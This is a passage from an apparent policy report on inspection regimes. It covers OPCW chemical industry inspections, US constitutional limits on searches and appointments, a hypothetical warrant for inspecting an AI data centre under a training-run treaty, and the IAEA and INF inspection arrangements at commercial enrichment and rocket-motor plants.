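The OPCW's algorithm weighs risk and the time since the last visit, so a risky plant that hasn't been inspected for years is more likely to be chosen than the formula suggests. Some of the 66 also make too little to be open to inspection, which raises the chances for the rest. The flame-retardant plant's chances might be well above average because of its phosphorus chemistry, but nobody outside the OPCW could say by how much. The UK National Authority estimates that inspectors visit Schedule 2 sites every three to four years,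 but gives no figure for plants like this one.

The treaty also limits how many inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities a country can receive each year. The limit is three plus 5% of the sites the country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. Britain's limit is about six, and it received close to that number in 2024. A country with 1,000 declared sites would reach the maximum of 20, so each site would have a 2% chance of being inspected in a year and about an 18% chance over ten years. A plant in one of the countries with the largest chemical industries is therefore likely to be inspected less often than a plant in Britain.

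India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the treaty's members, describes 241 industry inspections a year worldwide as the established practice before the pandemic. The plan for both 2024 and 2025 was 200, including 130 at other chemical production facilities. In its budget decision, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027.

Roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to inspection. If every site were equally likely to be selected, each would have about a 39% chance of being inspected over ten years at 241 inspections a year, and 35% at 210. The difference is small for any one company, but governments still care about it. India pressed for the full 241, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the return to that number and called industry verification a cornerstone of the treaty. China's Ministry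 of Foreign Affairs has called for reform of how the OPCW inspects industry.

The OPCW may not be able to afford 241 inspections. Its members set the 2027 budget only provisionally in 2025 and planned to review it a year later. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*, lists a decision by the OPCW's Executive Council on the draft 2027 budget, dated 7 October 2026. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that by late November the organisation was short of a quarter of its €83 million budget for 2026, mainly because the United States had not paid in full. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. A large member that accepts every inspection can therefore still weaken inspections everywhere, including in countries that have paid, by not paying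 in full.

### What routine inspections find

Inspectors mostly find paperwork errors. A company may have declared the wrong address, production range or number of plants. The OPCW usually asks it to correct these the next time it files. A more serious finding, an "issue requiring further attention", might be an entire plant missing from the declaration. The government must then submit a corrected declaration. The UK National Authority describes the worldwide number of such issues as relatively low. The most serious finding, an "uncertainty", is very rare.

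Correcting a declaration improves later inspections, because the OPCW cannot select a plant that the declaration leaves out. Companies that expect a visit also have a reason to keep better records.

No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a chemical weapons programme. One explanation is that declared plants do not make weapons, partly because their owners know that inspectors might come. Another, which also fits the inspection results, is that anyone making weapons would keep the work away from a declared plant.

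A declared plant that cheated would also have a decent chance of escaping detection. Inspectors at the flame-retardant plant check the current and previous years, so they could examine its 2025 production only during a visit in 2025 or 2026. The chance of a visit in either year is about 9% at the 2025 rate of inspection and about 17% at the 2024 rate. The plant would have five days to clean up before inspectors arrived. Sampling makes it harder to remove the evidence, because traces can remain in pipes and waste, but it is uncommon at this kind of plant. In Britain, the OPCW used it at one such site in 2024 and one in 2025.

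The tonnage limits are suited to detecting an army that wants a large stockpile, but a terrorist needs far less. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin that its members had made. Any production of sarin on that scale would be illegal under the treaty, but a group like this would not declare its laboratory, so inspectors would never visit it routinely. Police and export officials would have a better chance than inspectors of noticing the group's purchases.

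Governments have also hidden weapons from chemical inspectors. After Libya's revolution in 2011, the new government declared mustard gas munitions that Muammar Gaddafi's officials had concealed for years while inspectors oversaw the destruction of the declared stocks. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used a Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

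Inspectors have visited military sites far more often than these cases might suggest. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) counts 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by August 2025, excluding those in industry. Despite their long experience at declared sites, the inspectors did not know what was elsewhere.

### The inspection that nobody requests

The treaty provides for challenge inspections to investigate suspected secret plants. The inspection team is larger and may work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The state that requested the inspection can send an observer if the inspected state agrees.

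The twelve hours' notice covers only the time until the team lands. If the two sides disagree about the boundary of the site, the host can keep the team outside for up to 108 hours after that. Inspectors may therefore enter as late as 120 hours after the warning, which is as long as the notice for a routine visit to the flame-retardant plant. While they wait, they can watch the exits and check vehicles leaving the site, which would make it risky to drive away with a reactor, but people inside could still wipe a computer or wash out a tank.

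Britain and several other countries have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW, according to the UK National Authority, but no state has requested a real one.

Deterrence is the most favourable explanation for the lack of requests for challenge inspections, and it is probably part of the reason, but it cannot be the whole reason. A government that knows inspectors could turn up at any building may decide not to cheat, so an inspection might never be needed. But since 2018 the United States has formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and it has also accused Iran and Myanmar. It evidently did not think the threat of inspection had deterred them, yet it did not request one.

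The fear that inspectors will find nothing explains these cases better. The request has to name a site, so the accusing government needs good intelligence and may have to reveal some of it to persuade other members. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim to have been cleared, even if it moved the evidence the week before. The Executive Council can also consider making the accuser pay some of the costs if it decides the request was abusive.

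States may also worry about retaliation. A state that sends inspectors to a rival's laboratory may soon receive a request to inspect one of its own, perhaps at a defence site or a drug company with valuable secrets. This risk probably matters most to countries with large chemical and military research programmes, which also tend to have the best intelligence about other states.

Governments also have easier options than a challenge inspection. They can ask another state for an explanation, privately or through the OPCW, or invite OPCW experts into their own country to investigate. Britain invited the experts after the Salisbury poisoning. They collected samples and confirmed which poison the attackers had used, without needing Russia's permission. A challenge inspection would have required Britain to name a particular building in Russia, and the inspectors might have found it empty.

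No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the treaty. The risk of failure and the availability of softer methods explain this better than deterrence does. Disuse has probably made states more reluctant, because a first request would now look like an exceptional accusation. International inspectors are therefore unlikely to visit a company's undeclared plant unless the company's own government discovers it first.

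## What may a company refuse under constitutional law?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, and it usually requires officials to get a warrant from a judge first. Even if the US government discovered a secret chemical plant, it could not simply take inspectors inside. A treaty cannot set this protection aside, because under the Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits. Many of the largest companies that a future agreement would have to cover are American, so its inspections would depend heavily on what US courts let those companies refuse.

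### When officials need a warrant

Since the US Supreme Court decided *See v. City of Seattle* in 1967, a company has generally been able to turn away a routine inspector who has no warrant. The Court overturned the conviction of Norman See, who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without one.

The Court accepted the administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection, because requiring the evidence expected in a criminal case would have made routine inspection almost impossible. A fire inspector, for example, rarely has reason to suspect a particular warehouse. The government can get an administrative warrant by showing that it chose the site under reasonable, neutral standards, without any evidence that the owner has done something wrong.

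In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; the agency had picked it through its selection process. The owner refused to let the inspector in, and the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant. But the Court added that the agency could have got one without suspecting a violation, by showing that it had picked the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria.

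Some industries get less protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers without a warrant checked the vehicles in a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen ones. The Court allowed the search because dismantling cars was a "closely regulated" business, whose owners should expect inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating such an industry and must need warrantless inspections to regulate it effectively. The law must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

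*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. By five votes to four, the Court struck the rule down because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It found that ordinary licensing and hygiene rules did not make hotels closely regulated.

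### The government's case for chemical inspections

The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, described three lawful ways to inspect a chemical plant. Most companies would consent, since the industry supported the treaty, and a search by consent needs no warrant. If the owner of a declared plant refused, the government would seek an administrative warrant. The OPCW would have picked the plant by neutral criteria, and the owner would have known from the declaration that inspectors might come. For an undeclared site, the government might need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the law.

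The Justice Department conceded that there would sometimes be too little evidence for an inspection to go ahead. It argued that the United States would still be complying with the treaty, which lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches. That is a fair reading of the text, but it also means that an American company's right to refuse is strongest at undeclared sites, where the treaty depends on challenge inspections.

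The department argued that chemical manufacturing was closely regulated because four environmental laws already covered most of the plants. *Patel* makes that harder to defend, but the government doesn't need the argument for declared plants, because *Barlow's* allows administrative warrants for ordinary businesses. An undeclared site is different because no neutral plan selects it. Another government names it because it suspects a violation, and a judge will want to see the grounds for that suspicion.

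### Searches without suspicion

In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1998 law review article, Ronald Rotunda argued that even the routine system might be unconstitutional. He relied on *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law requiring candidates for state office to pass a drug test, partly because candidates could choose the date and stay clean beforehand. Rotunda saw a similar flaw in the treaty. During a challenge inspection, inspectors may check lorries leaving the site but not personal cars, and a car boot can hold enough nerve agent to kill many people. He thought a search so easy to evade could not justify the intrusion.

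*Chandler* is an awkward precedent for chemical plants because it concerned tests on people's bodies, whereas the Court has long allowed inspections of businesses not suspected of wrongdoing if a neutral plan selects them. The exemption for cars also protects employees' privacy, so Rotunda's reasoning implies that a more intrusive treaty without it might have been easier to defend.

Roger Pilon, of the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to having an exception for closely regulated industries at all, because he thought it allowed an agency to escape the Fourth Amendment by regulating an industry heavily enough. He also told Congress that inspections that served the treaty's purpose would violate Americans' rights, and that changing the treaty to make it constitutional would defeat that purpose.

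Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that officials would probably be unable to meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements for a challenge inspection, so the inspections on which the treaty relied would be impractical in the United States. They also objected to an early version of the implementing bill that would have stopped courts from blocking an inspection. Britain has such a rule, but they thought it would be unconstitutional in the United States.

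### Foreign officials and federal power

Another objection was that the inspectors would not be properly appointed. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints "officers of the United States", usually with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let courts or heads of departments appoint junior ones. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997) reprints testimony by John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, who argued that OPCW staff would be acting as officers without an appointment. They would choose American sites, walk through them, read documents and question employees, all under authority from federal law. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court had held that any appointee with significant authority under federal law is an officer. Yoo reasoned that if tax inspectors and army chaplains were officers, OPCW inspectors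 were too. Americans also had no way to dismiss an official in The Hague who abused the power.

The Justice Department had taken the opposite view in a May 1996 memo, concluding that the clause covers only people who hold positions in the federal government, which members of international bodies do not. It relied on old Supreme Court cases holding that neither a surgeon whom the pensions office paid by the examination nor a merchant who valued imported goods for a single dispute was an officer. But the department acknowledged that giving federal power to outsiders could raise other constitutional problems, including whether Congress had delegated too much of its authority.

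Yoo replied in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) that this would make the clause easy to evade. On the department's theory, Congress could have avoided the problem in *Buckley* by giving the Federal Election Commission's powers to members of Common Cause, a private campaign group. This is a strong answer to the department's broadest claim, but Yoo also thought Congress could fix much of the problem. Each search could require approval from a judge with real power to refuse it, American officials could do the searching while foreign inspectors advised them, or the OPCW could rely on agreements with individual plants.

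No reported court decision appears to settle whether an OPCW inspection satisfies either the Fourth Amendment or the Appointments Clause, probably because companies have had little reason to sue. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prosecutors had used against a Pennsylvania woman who spread chemicals on a romantic rival's door handles and letterbox. The Court held that the law did not cover such a local crime and did not decide the larger constitutional questions. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as binding American law, partly out of concern about delegating lawmaking to an international body.

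According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. An OPCW inspector who spends a day at a U.S. plant, with a federal escort and a judge's warrant, is probably not an officer.

### What Congress wrote into the law

The Senate backed the treaty by 74 votes to 26 but attached 28 conditions, and Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998. The act lets a company withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". It also requires stronger evidence for some inspections than the administration had proposed.

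| Inspection without the company's consent | Justice Department's plan, 1996 | Act of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, at a declared site | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Challenge, at a declared site | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant |
| Challenge, at an undeclared site | Probably a criminal warrant | Criminal warrant |

The judge issues an administrative warrant almost automatically once the government swears that the plant has to report under the treaty, that the OPCW selected it by the proper method, and that the visit will stay within the limits on time and frequency. The judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant, normally without hearing from the company. For a challenge inspection, the judge needs evidence of a violation, and the government must give the judge whatever the accusing state has supplied.

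A company may withhold consent to an inspection, but it may not wilfully obstruct one that has been authorised. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 1998) sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A company that kept inspectors out for 30 days after a judge had issued a warrant could owe up to $750,000, before later adjustments for inflation. A knowing violation is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison.

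Many of the other terms in the U.S. Code address specific concerns. Officials must try to notify the company in writing within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. An FBI agent accompanies inspectors on every visit, except at plants that destroy the government's own chemical weapons. The act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from these visits, presumably so that companies need not worry that a treaty visit will lead to a pollution case. Inspectors may not see data on finances, prices, personnel, research or patents unless the treaty requires it.

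The president has powers that a company lacks. No court can review a president's objection to an individual inspector, and the U.S. Code allows the president to refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security interests. The treaty has no such general exception, so a president who used this power to stop a routine inspection would probably put the country in breach.

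These terms helped a doubtful treaty win the support of most senators. Senators worried about foreign spies got the FBI agent and the rule that samples must stay in the United States, while those worried about civil liberties got judges and warrants. Pilon was too pessimistic about routine inspections, which have gone ahead under the act. His prediction fits challenge inspections better, because an American company can insist on evidence that the accusing government may be unable or unwilling to produce.

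The concessions had other drawbacks. If inspectors find something suspicious in an American sample, they have to settle the matter on site or in an American laboratory, and a rival government may not trust the result. Other countries can copy this rule or the national security exception, and American diplomats would find it hard to object. The argument over the act also delayed OPCW inspections of American industry, which began only in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect.

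### Who pays for a lost secret

A company that cannot keep inspectors out may still seek payment under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Trade secrets can count as property.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data that Monsanto had given to federal regulators, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for using or disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. It owed nothing for data that Monsanto had submitted under a law that openly allowed those uses. An inspection law can therefore reduce later compensation claims by specifying in advance what officials may share and with whom. But a law that allowed wide sharing would be much harder to pass over companies' objections.

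Congress was more generous with chemical inspections. The treaty gives a company no claim against the OPCW, but the U.S. Code lets it sue the American government, which cannot plead immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which officials try to get redress through diplomacy. If it then presents initial evidence that an inspector took or disclosed a secret without permission, the government must disprove the claim. If the government is held liable, it must impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces sanctions for at least five years, unless the president waives them.

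Compensation is a limited remedy for a company whose main asset is information, because payment would not make a disclosed secret confidential again. Rotunda notes that compensation is usually based on the owner's loss, which could be enormous for the recipe behind a leading product. A court would struggle to estimate that loss.

Companies may also claim compensation for the entry itself. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. It held that the rule took the farmers' property, because the right to keep people out is part of owning land. The majority made exceptions for reasonable health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a licence or permit, and for traditional searches, such as those under a criminal warrant.

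International inspectors could fall on either side of that line. They do not work for the government that lets them in, and many chemical plants hold no licence that depends on the treaty. But a short visit to check compliance with a safety law is very different from regular access for union organisers. Even if a company won, the usual remedy would be payment, and probably a small one for a day's access.

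### European companies

The European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's home and correspondence. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to a lawyer's office, although it accepted that governments might have more freedom to enter business premises than homes. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it ruled for road-building companies after competition officials had raided them and seized thousands of documents without a judge's approval.

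European judges care less than American ones about whether inspectors get a warrant first. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials had inspected a bakery company without one. The European Court of Human Rights said that a thorough court review afterwards could have made up for the missing warrant, but the Czech courts had not provided such a review. In *Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy* (2025), it objected that Italian law gave tax officials too much discretion over business inspections. The neutral criteria in *Barlow's* address a similar concern.

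*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) is more relevant to a data centre. Three companies shared a computer server, and tax officials demanded a copy of everything on it, including files with nothing to do with tax. The European Court found no violation, because the officials had sealed the copy pending a complaint, the companies could attend its opening, and Norwegian law limited what the officials could keep.

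Britain bars companies from challenging a chemical inspection in court until it is over. That rule has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge in Europe if the later review is serious. In the United States, a company that refused consent could insist on a warrant before inspectors entered.

### A warrant for a data centre

Suppose the United States joins an agreement that limits the size of AI training runs, and a company declares a data centre in Virginia with 50,000 AI chips. Inspectors want to check that its training runs match the declaration, and the company refuses.

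The government would be unwise to skip the warrant on the grounds that AI is closely regulated. AI is not among the four industries in *Patel*, and it has no long history of close federal supervision. The best counter-argument comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, in which the Supreme Court said that a new industry, such as nuclear power, could qualify if it posed grave dangers. A detailed licensing law for AI might eventually persuade a court to accept the comparison, but litigation over the first inspections could take years.

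An administrative warrant is safer, and Congress could make one available by adapting the chemical law. The statute would need to settle:

- which data centres must register, for example all those above a certain computing capacity;
- how officials choose among them, perhaps by a lottery that gives larger sites a higher chance;
- what inspectors may examine, such as chips, electricity meters and records of computing jobs, and what they may not, such as customers' messages;
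- how long a visit may last and how often inspectors may return;
- which American official authorises the visit and leads the team.

If the lottery picked the Virginia site, that official would swear that the selection followed the rules, and a judge could issue the warrant the same day. The company would then face penalties if it refused entry. Officials who needed only records could use a subpoena, which the company could contest before complying. A company might use the delay to delete its logs, but *Patel* allows officers who reasonably suspect tampering to guard the records until the hearing.

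An undeclared site is harder to inspect. Suppose a foreign government suspects a banned training run in a Texas warehouse and points to satellite pictures of cooling equipment. Under a law like the 1998 act, the US government would need a criminal warrant because the warehouse was not chosen by lottery. Investigators could subpoena the electricity company's records, which the warehouse's owner generally has little constitutional right to protect. The records might show that the building uses as much power as a small town, but so might those of a data centre used to answer users' questions. A judge might well decide that this was not probable cause.

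Congress could narrow this gap by making it a crime to operate a large data centre without registering it. Investigators would then only need evidence that the warehouse held a large number of unregistered chips. Power bills and delivery records might well provide it. Once inside with a lawful warrant, investigators could look for evidence of what the chips were doing, within the limits the judge had set.

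Continuous monitoring raises a further problem, because a warrant of this kind expires. If inspectors wanted to leave a device attached to the chips or keep someone permanently on site, Congress would probably have to make access a condition of a licence, which would also help under *Cedar Point*. The chemical law is a poor model here because it forbids requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the treaty, in return for a federal contract or benefit. An AI law that copied this clause could make such licences much harder to defend.

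Permanent foreign inspectors would also revive the dispute over appointments. The Justice Department's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) defines a federal office as a continuing position with some of the government's sovereign power. A foreign inspector stationed in Virginia all year, with authority to demand records, comes closer to holding such an office than a chemist who visits for a day. The safer design would give that authority to an American official and let the foreign inspector watch, ask questions and report home.

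## How have nuclear and missile inspectors worked in commercial plants without taking their secrets?

From 1988 to 2001, Soviet and later Russian inspectors were permanently stationed at a private rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. They watched the gate but had no right to go inside. In the same period, IAEA inspectors in Europe walked through commercial uranium enrichment plants whose owners told them very little about how the machines worked. Both groups had to answer a question about weapons at sites where the owners wanted to keep much of the information secret.

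### How nuclear inspectors reach a company

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Like chemical inspections, they apply to a company through its government. The agency's statute allows it to apply safeguards to a state's nuclear activities at that state's request (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. By 2021, more than 180 countries had safeguards agreements (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021).

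The government then has to make the company comply, usually through a law or the plant's licence. For each plant, the IAEA and the state negotiate a facility attachment, the nuclear counterpart of a chemical plant's facility agreement. The company normally helps to draft it. If one step of the process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask the IAEA to draw an accounting boundary around it. Inspectors then measure what goes in and out, and the company keeps the step secret.

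These agreements concentrated on declared nuclear material, which is how Iraq got round them. Van Moyland, in *The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'*, writes that governments gave the agency's reform plans enormous support at first, then hesitated when they saw the burdens they might have to take on. The result, in 1997, was the Model Additional Protocol, which widened what states must declare to include some companies that never handle uranium, such as makers of centrifuge parts.

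The protocol also lets inspectors make short visits, called complementary access, to places outside the regular measuring points to check for undeclared work or clear up an inconsistency. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory test it for traces of uranium or plutonium. The state can insist on managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, but inspectors must still be able to get credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on.

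Britain, which has nuclear weapons, accepts safeguards on its civil plants voluntarily. Its protocol, published by the UK government (2024), requires the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and to keep its activities to the minimum needed for the protocol's purpose. According to the IAEA, the protocol took effect on 31 December 2020, replacing an earlier one that included Euratom.

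### Why enrichment was the hard case

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most reactors and some bombs depend on. Power stations typically need 3% to 5%, and a weapon needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion slightly by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. A commercial plant links thousands of centrifuges into groups called cascades. An operator who rearranged the pipes, or fed the product through again, could use the same machines to make material for a bomb.

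Enriching enough uranium for a bomb would not take long. The industry measures enrichment work in separative work units, and making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 of them if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. The IAEA's benchmark for a bomb's worth is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is about 28 kilograms of 90% uranium.

28 × 193 ≈ 5,400 units

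A plant with a capacity of 1 million units a year does about 2,740 a day, which is enough enrichment for a bomb every two days. Rearranging the cascades would add time and make them less efficient, but a large plant would need to divert only a small part of its capacity.

Inspectors can learn a good deal by weighing and sampling cylinders, without going near the centrifuges. A plant of this size takes in roughly 200 large cylinders of natural uranium a year and fills about 190 smaller ones with product. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant turns them into one tonne of 4.4% fuel, which contains 44 kilograms, the nine tonnes of waste should contain the other 27 kilograms, a concentration of about 0.3%. A lower concentration means that some uranium-235 is missing.

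This calculation works only for uranium that the company has declared. If the operator brought in an undeclared cylinder, enriched its contents and took everything out again, the books would still balance. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, examined this problem for a plant that the United States was building at Portsmouth, Ohio. They thought the most important task was to rule out highly enriched uranium, and that access to the cascade building was clearly relevant to it.

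The cascade hall was also the place companies least wanted inspectors to see. Urenco, the enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, competed for customers, and its advantage lay in the rotors, bearings and materials of its centrifuges. Those details could also help another country build a secret plant. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch firm that worked for Urenco, had taken centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. Governments therefore had a sound security reason to support Urenco's secrecy, even though it hindered inspectors who were trying to prevent the spread of weapons.

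### Two hours to open the door

The dispute came to a head at Urenco's plant in Almelo, in the Netherlands. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA official recalls that the plant's operators refused to let inspectors in. From outside, the inspectors could not give any assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983, sought terms both sides could accept. Its six parties were the United States, Japan, Australia, the three Urenco countries acting as one party, the IAEA, and Euratom, which inspects European plants under its own powers. The Urenco countries struggled to stay united. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used government documents to show that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make a separate deal for Almelo. Walker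 thinks joint ownership probably slowed the negotiations but was still worth having, because sharing an enrichment company itself discouraged the spread of weapons.

One compromise was to send in instruments instead of people. Gordon and colleagues considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes for the Portsmouth plant, and judged 84 practical enough to examine further. In one approach, plant staff would carry a sealed radiation detector through the hall while the inspector waited outside and tracked its position. They considered this the most technically difficult option and doubted that it would work. Combining a suitable radiation instrument with a visual check of the equipment could meet all their aims, which was a strong argument for letting someone in to look.

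The parties settled on "limited frequency unannounced access". At a plant of up to 1 million units a year, inspectors could ask to enter the cascade halls without warning between four and twelve times a year, and the operator had two hours to admit them. That gave staff enough time to put away drawings or cover an open machine, but not to restore the declared layout by removing the extra pipes and cylinders needed to make bomb material.

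Inside, the inspectors follow an agreed route. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) explains that they look for pipes that leave the cascade area without appearing on the drawings, changes to the layout, and places where somebody could feed in or draw off uranium. They can also take radiation measurements and, in some cases, samples. The company may use curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a spot would not protect the secret well enough. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant in a room that both the IAEA and the state have sealed.

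Inspectors see rows of centrifuge casings and the pipes that connect them, but the centrifuges stay closed, so inspectors don't learn what the rotors are made of, how fast they spin or how the bearings work. They can check whether the visible plant matches the declared one and whether there are signs of highly enriched uranium. They have much less direct evidence of how much each machine could enrich. If a company fitted better rotors inside the same casings, the hall might look the same.

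Other checks narrow that gap. The IAEA wants every cylinder to be available for checking and aims to verify at least 20% of the material flow, chosen at random. If an operator falsified ten cylinders and inspectors checked a random 20%, the chance of missing all ten would be about 11% (0.8^10). Some plants also enter their cylinder data in an electronic mailbox before they know whether inspectors are coming, so they cannot correct a false entry when inspectors arrive.

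Since 1996 inspectors have also used environmental samples to look for enrichment above the declared level. Particles too small to see can survive a hurried clean-up, which makes the two hours' warning less useful to a cheat. But the particles can be hard to interpret. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran said they had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA took about two years to conclude that the evidence largely supported this explanation for most of the particles.

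Nobody has publicly shown that a plant operating under the Hexapartite rules secretly made highly enriched uranium. The countries that wrote the rules had little reason to try, so this record is better evidence that companies can tolerate the inspections than that the inspections would catch a determined government. Urenco, at least, has become comfortable enough with inspectors that it has agreed to host a centre at its English plant, Capenhurst, where the IAEA will train them.

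### Brazil's screens

Brazil's plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, belongs to a state company and uses centrifuges that the Brazilian navy developed. In 2004, before the plant started up, Brazil put screens around the machines and refused to let the IAEA see behind them. Brazil said it was protecting a valuable design, but some outside experts suspected that it was hiding how much of the design had come from abroad.

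After months of argument, the IAEA agreed that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around Brazil's cascades but not the centrifuges. Brazil had not accepted an Additional Protocol, which would have given the agency wider access.

At Almelo inspectors could see the machines' casings, but at Resende screens hid the machines entirely. Inspectors can still account for the uranium if they can see everything that enters and leaves the screened area, including any pipe that might carry uranium to an undeclared cylinder. But screens make it harder to judge how many machines are running and how much they could produce, and so how much spare capacity the operator might have for secret work.

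This gap may be acceptable at a small plant, but it would matter more at a large one, where a small fraction of the capacity would be enough for a weapon. The compromise also worried diplomats who expected Iran to ask for the same treatment. Once inspectors make a concession to protect one plant's secrets, other owners can cite it, including any who are hiding more than a design.

### At the gate in Utah

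The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missile factories on both sides would keep making rockets that the treaty allowed, so each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years.

The Americans wanted to monitor the state factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, because it had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. The United States had no such overlap between its own banned and permitted missiles, but the treaty was reciprocal, so the Soviet Union could also monitor a plant. It chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile until June 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists'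 *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, it was the only American defence plant where Soviet inspectors were ever continuously present.

The US government agreed to inspections at private plants before consulting all the companies involved. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* reported that the Secretary of State would not name the plants until officials had told the companies and their members of Congress. Hercules could not easily object, because it sold rocket motors to the government that had promised the access. Even so, the general in charge of the American inspection agency thanked the company for cooperating "after a difficult start".

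The company's main protection was a fence. Magna was part of a large complex that also made other rocket motors, so the Pershing area had to be separated from the rest, as the inspection agency's director explained (Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*). Hercules and the agency enclosed 185 acres with a double chain-link fence nine feet high and two miles long, and the Soviet inspectors could patrol outside it. The company trained its employees in security, and American escorts accompanied the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as Lajoie said at the time.

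Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the fenced area each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Anything big enough to hold a Pershing II first stage had to leave by a single road, past the Soviet post. Inspectors also watched two smaller exits, where they could see that each vehicle was too small to hold one.

At the main gate, the Soviet inspectors used a tape and a measuring rod to check whether cargo exceeded the dimensions of a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The two governments later lowered the length limit to 3.25 metres. American escorts confirmed the measurements. The Soviet side had the right to install an X-ray machine but never did, so its inspectors learned the size of the larger motors without seeing how Hercules made them or what was inside the casing.

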